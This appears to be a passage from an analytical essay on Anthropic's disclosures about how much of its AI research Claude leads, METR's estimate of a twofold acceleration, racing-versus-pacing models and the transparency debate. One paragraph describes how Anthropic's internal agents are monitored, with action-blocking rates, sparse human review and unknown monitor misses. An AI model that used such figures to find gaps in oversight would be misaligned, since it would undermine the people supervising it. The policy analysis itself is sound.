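On 17 September, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research its model, Claude, was doing. It used a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

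Anthropic classified its work using internal records, including Slack messages. It found that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

A rival might easily mistake the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads for a measure of speed. Suppose the percentages refer to the time the work would take people on their own. If the work Claude leads took no time and the rest went no faster, research would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If the 64 per cent on which Claude collaborates also took half as long, the figure would be 1/(0.32 + 0.10), or about 2.4. The 26 per cent is therefore compatible with a modest speed-up or a very large one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports one reason why the share of work and the speed-up differ: people at Anthropic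 struggled to review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration is much more useful to a rival that wants to know how fast Anthropic is progressing. METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with wide uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. METR gave little weight to employees' estimates, which suggested that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive.

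The two disclosures together suggest that AI can substantially speed up AI research, which could be a reason to hurry. In the pacing model's numerical case, with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each of two evenly matched firms, slightly more than racing. If they learned that AI could double their top speed while safety research continued at its old pace, racing would be worth 1/(3 + 0.9 − 2), or 0.53, and permanent joint pacing would no longer be an equilibrium. The hazard would have to exceed 1.5 to make pacing better again. The hazard might well rise that far, since faster firms would get further ahead of safety research, but the firms would have a reason to pace only if they believed it had.

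The prediction from Emery and colleagues' model is more mixed. A rival might compete less if it cannot match the acceleration, because it would expect to fall further behind. If it can, it may see the next few months as decisive, because whoever automates research first could turn a small lead into a large one.

Anthropic intended the figures to help outsiders monitor a possible slowdown. It published them five days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and wrote that it would expect the figures to change if companies coordinated their pace. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in May to publish more about its internal acceleration. The company now plans to update the measures regularly, which is a weak commitment but would make it suspicious if the updates suddenly stopped.

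The measures would need additions to work as evidence of conduct. If Anthropic did half as much research with the same mix of tasks, Claude would still lead 26 per cent of it. Anthropic also reported that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety. If it halved the rest, the safety share would rise to about 11.3 per cent (6/53). If it doubled the computing power for safety and left the rest unchanged, the share would be the same (12/106). A rival would need the total as well as the share to tell a slowdown from an expansion.

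A developer's conduct also includes how it oversees its AI systems. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked each action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people looked at about 50 of them. An outsider can tell from these figures that the company monitors its agents, but not how many dangerous actions the monitors missed.

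Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic urged other developers to publish figures similar to its own. The day before, OpenAI had promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Because OpenAI's promise came first, it could not have been a response to Anthropic's figures.

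Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. But Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that laboratories should rely on independent evaluators. None of these statements shows that any company slowed down. METR's benchmark figure could not show a slowdown at Anthropic either, because it covers the whole period since October 2025 and METR stopped work less than seven weeks after Amodei's essay.

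### The argument over transparency

Supporters of transparency think developers can show collective restraint only if they can see what the others are doing. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and called for a mechanism that would let laboratories in several countries verify a slowdown. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, which supports this view. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that more than 1,300 people, including senior staff from the main Western laboratories, have signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on the necessary tools.

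Some supporters of disclosure want different evidence from what developers usually publish. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that existing data consist mainly of capability benchmarks. They propose measuring whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether human oversight can keep up. A developer that published only benchmark scores would show rivals the results most likely to make them hurry, without the evidence on safety and oversight that might reassure them.

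Amodei now considers transparency insufficient. He wants compulsory testing and audits, and an authority that can block the release of unsafe models, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. A developer would then depend less on its rivals' goodwill, but the authority would still need to know what those rivals had built.

One argument against publicity is that it can help competitors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness could intensify a race and lead developers to accept more risk to finish first. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, explained the redactions in METR's report in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. He added that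 the information was commercially sensitive and that redacting it made METR's work harder to check.

McCandlish's argument is about methods, so it is compatible with publishing evidence of the pace of progress. In practice, the two are hard to separate, because rivals who learn that AI assistance accounts for most of the acceleration know where to invest, even without the details. METR also saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. Investors as well as rivals could read this shortly before Anthropic's planned initial public offering. The timing gave the company a financial reason to look fast, but it had understated the acceleration in its own public report, so it is hard to accuse it of exaggeration.

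The METR report seems to have changed what people outside the company believed. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report led many observers to expect self-improving AI systems sooner. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Those who favour publicity could take this as proof that outsiders had been badly informed, but opponents who fear its effects could reply that rivals read the same report and may now hurry to catch up.

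Others object to the slowdown that transparency is supposed to support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites warnings by Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Companies that privately tell each other how fast they are developing AI could also use that information to limit competition. Reporting to an independent body instead would reduce that danger.

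### What nobody has measured

The models cannot predict whether a disclosure will calm a race without estimates of how decisive the race is, how large the true gap is and how quickly rivals would detect a change of course. Nobody has good estimates for frontier AI.

The Elo formula has the same shape as the logistic function that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to represent decisiveness. But it gives the chance that a voter will prefer one model's answer to another's, and nobody knows how that relates to the chance of winning the race. If research becomes largely automated, a lead too small to affect many votes could become very important.

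The gap between developers' released models may differ greatly from the gap between their unreleased ones. One of the models in METR's report finished training in July and was still unreleased on 5 November, at least 97 days later. At twice the earlier pace of progress, 97 days is enough for advances that would previously have taken more than six months. METR examined only Anthropic, so its report cannot show whether OpenAI or Google also had unreleased models of similar strength.

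For detection lags, the best available evidence is how long developers took to publish what they chose to reveal:

| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI decides that Astra may be Critical | 6 August | 7 August | 1 day |
| OpenAI restarts a large training run | 28 August | 1 September | 4 days |
| Anthropic measures its use of computing power | Week to 20 July | 17 September | 59 days |
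| Anthropic finishes training one of its unreleased models | July | 5 November | At least 97 days |

A company secretly breaking an agreement would not disclose it, so the delay before others found out could be much longer. The longest delay at which the threat of renewed racing still deters cheating depends heavily on the hazard. Without an estimate of the hazard, or of how many months a unit of time in the pacing model represents, nobody can say whether even a four-day delay is short enough.
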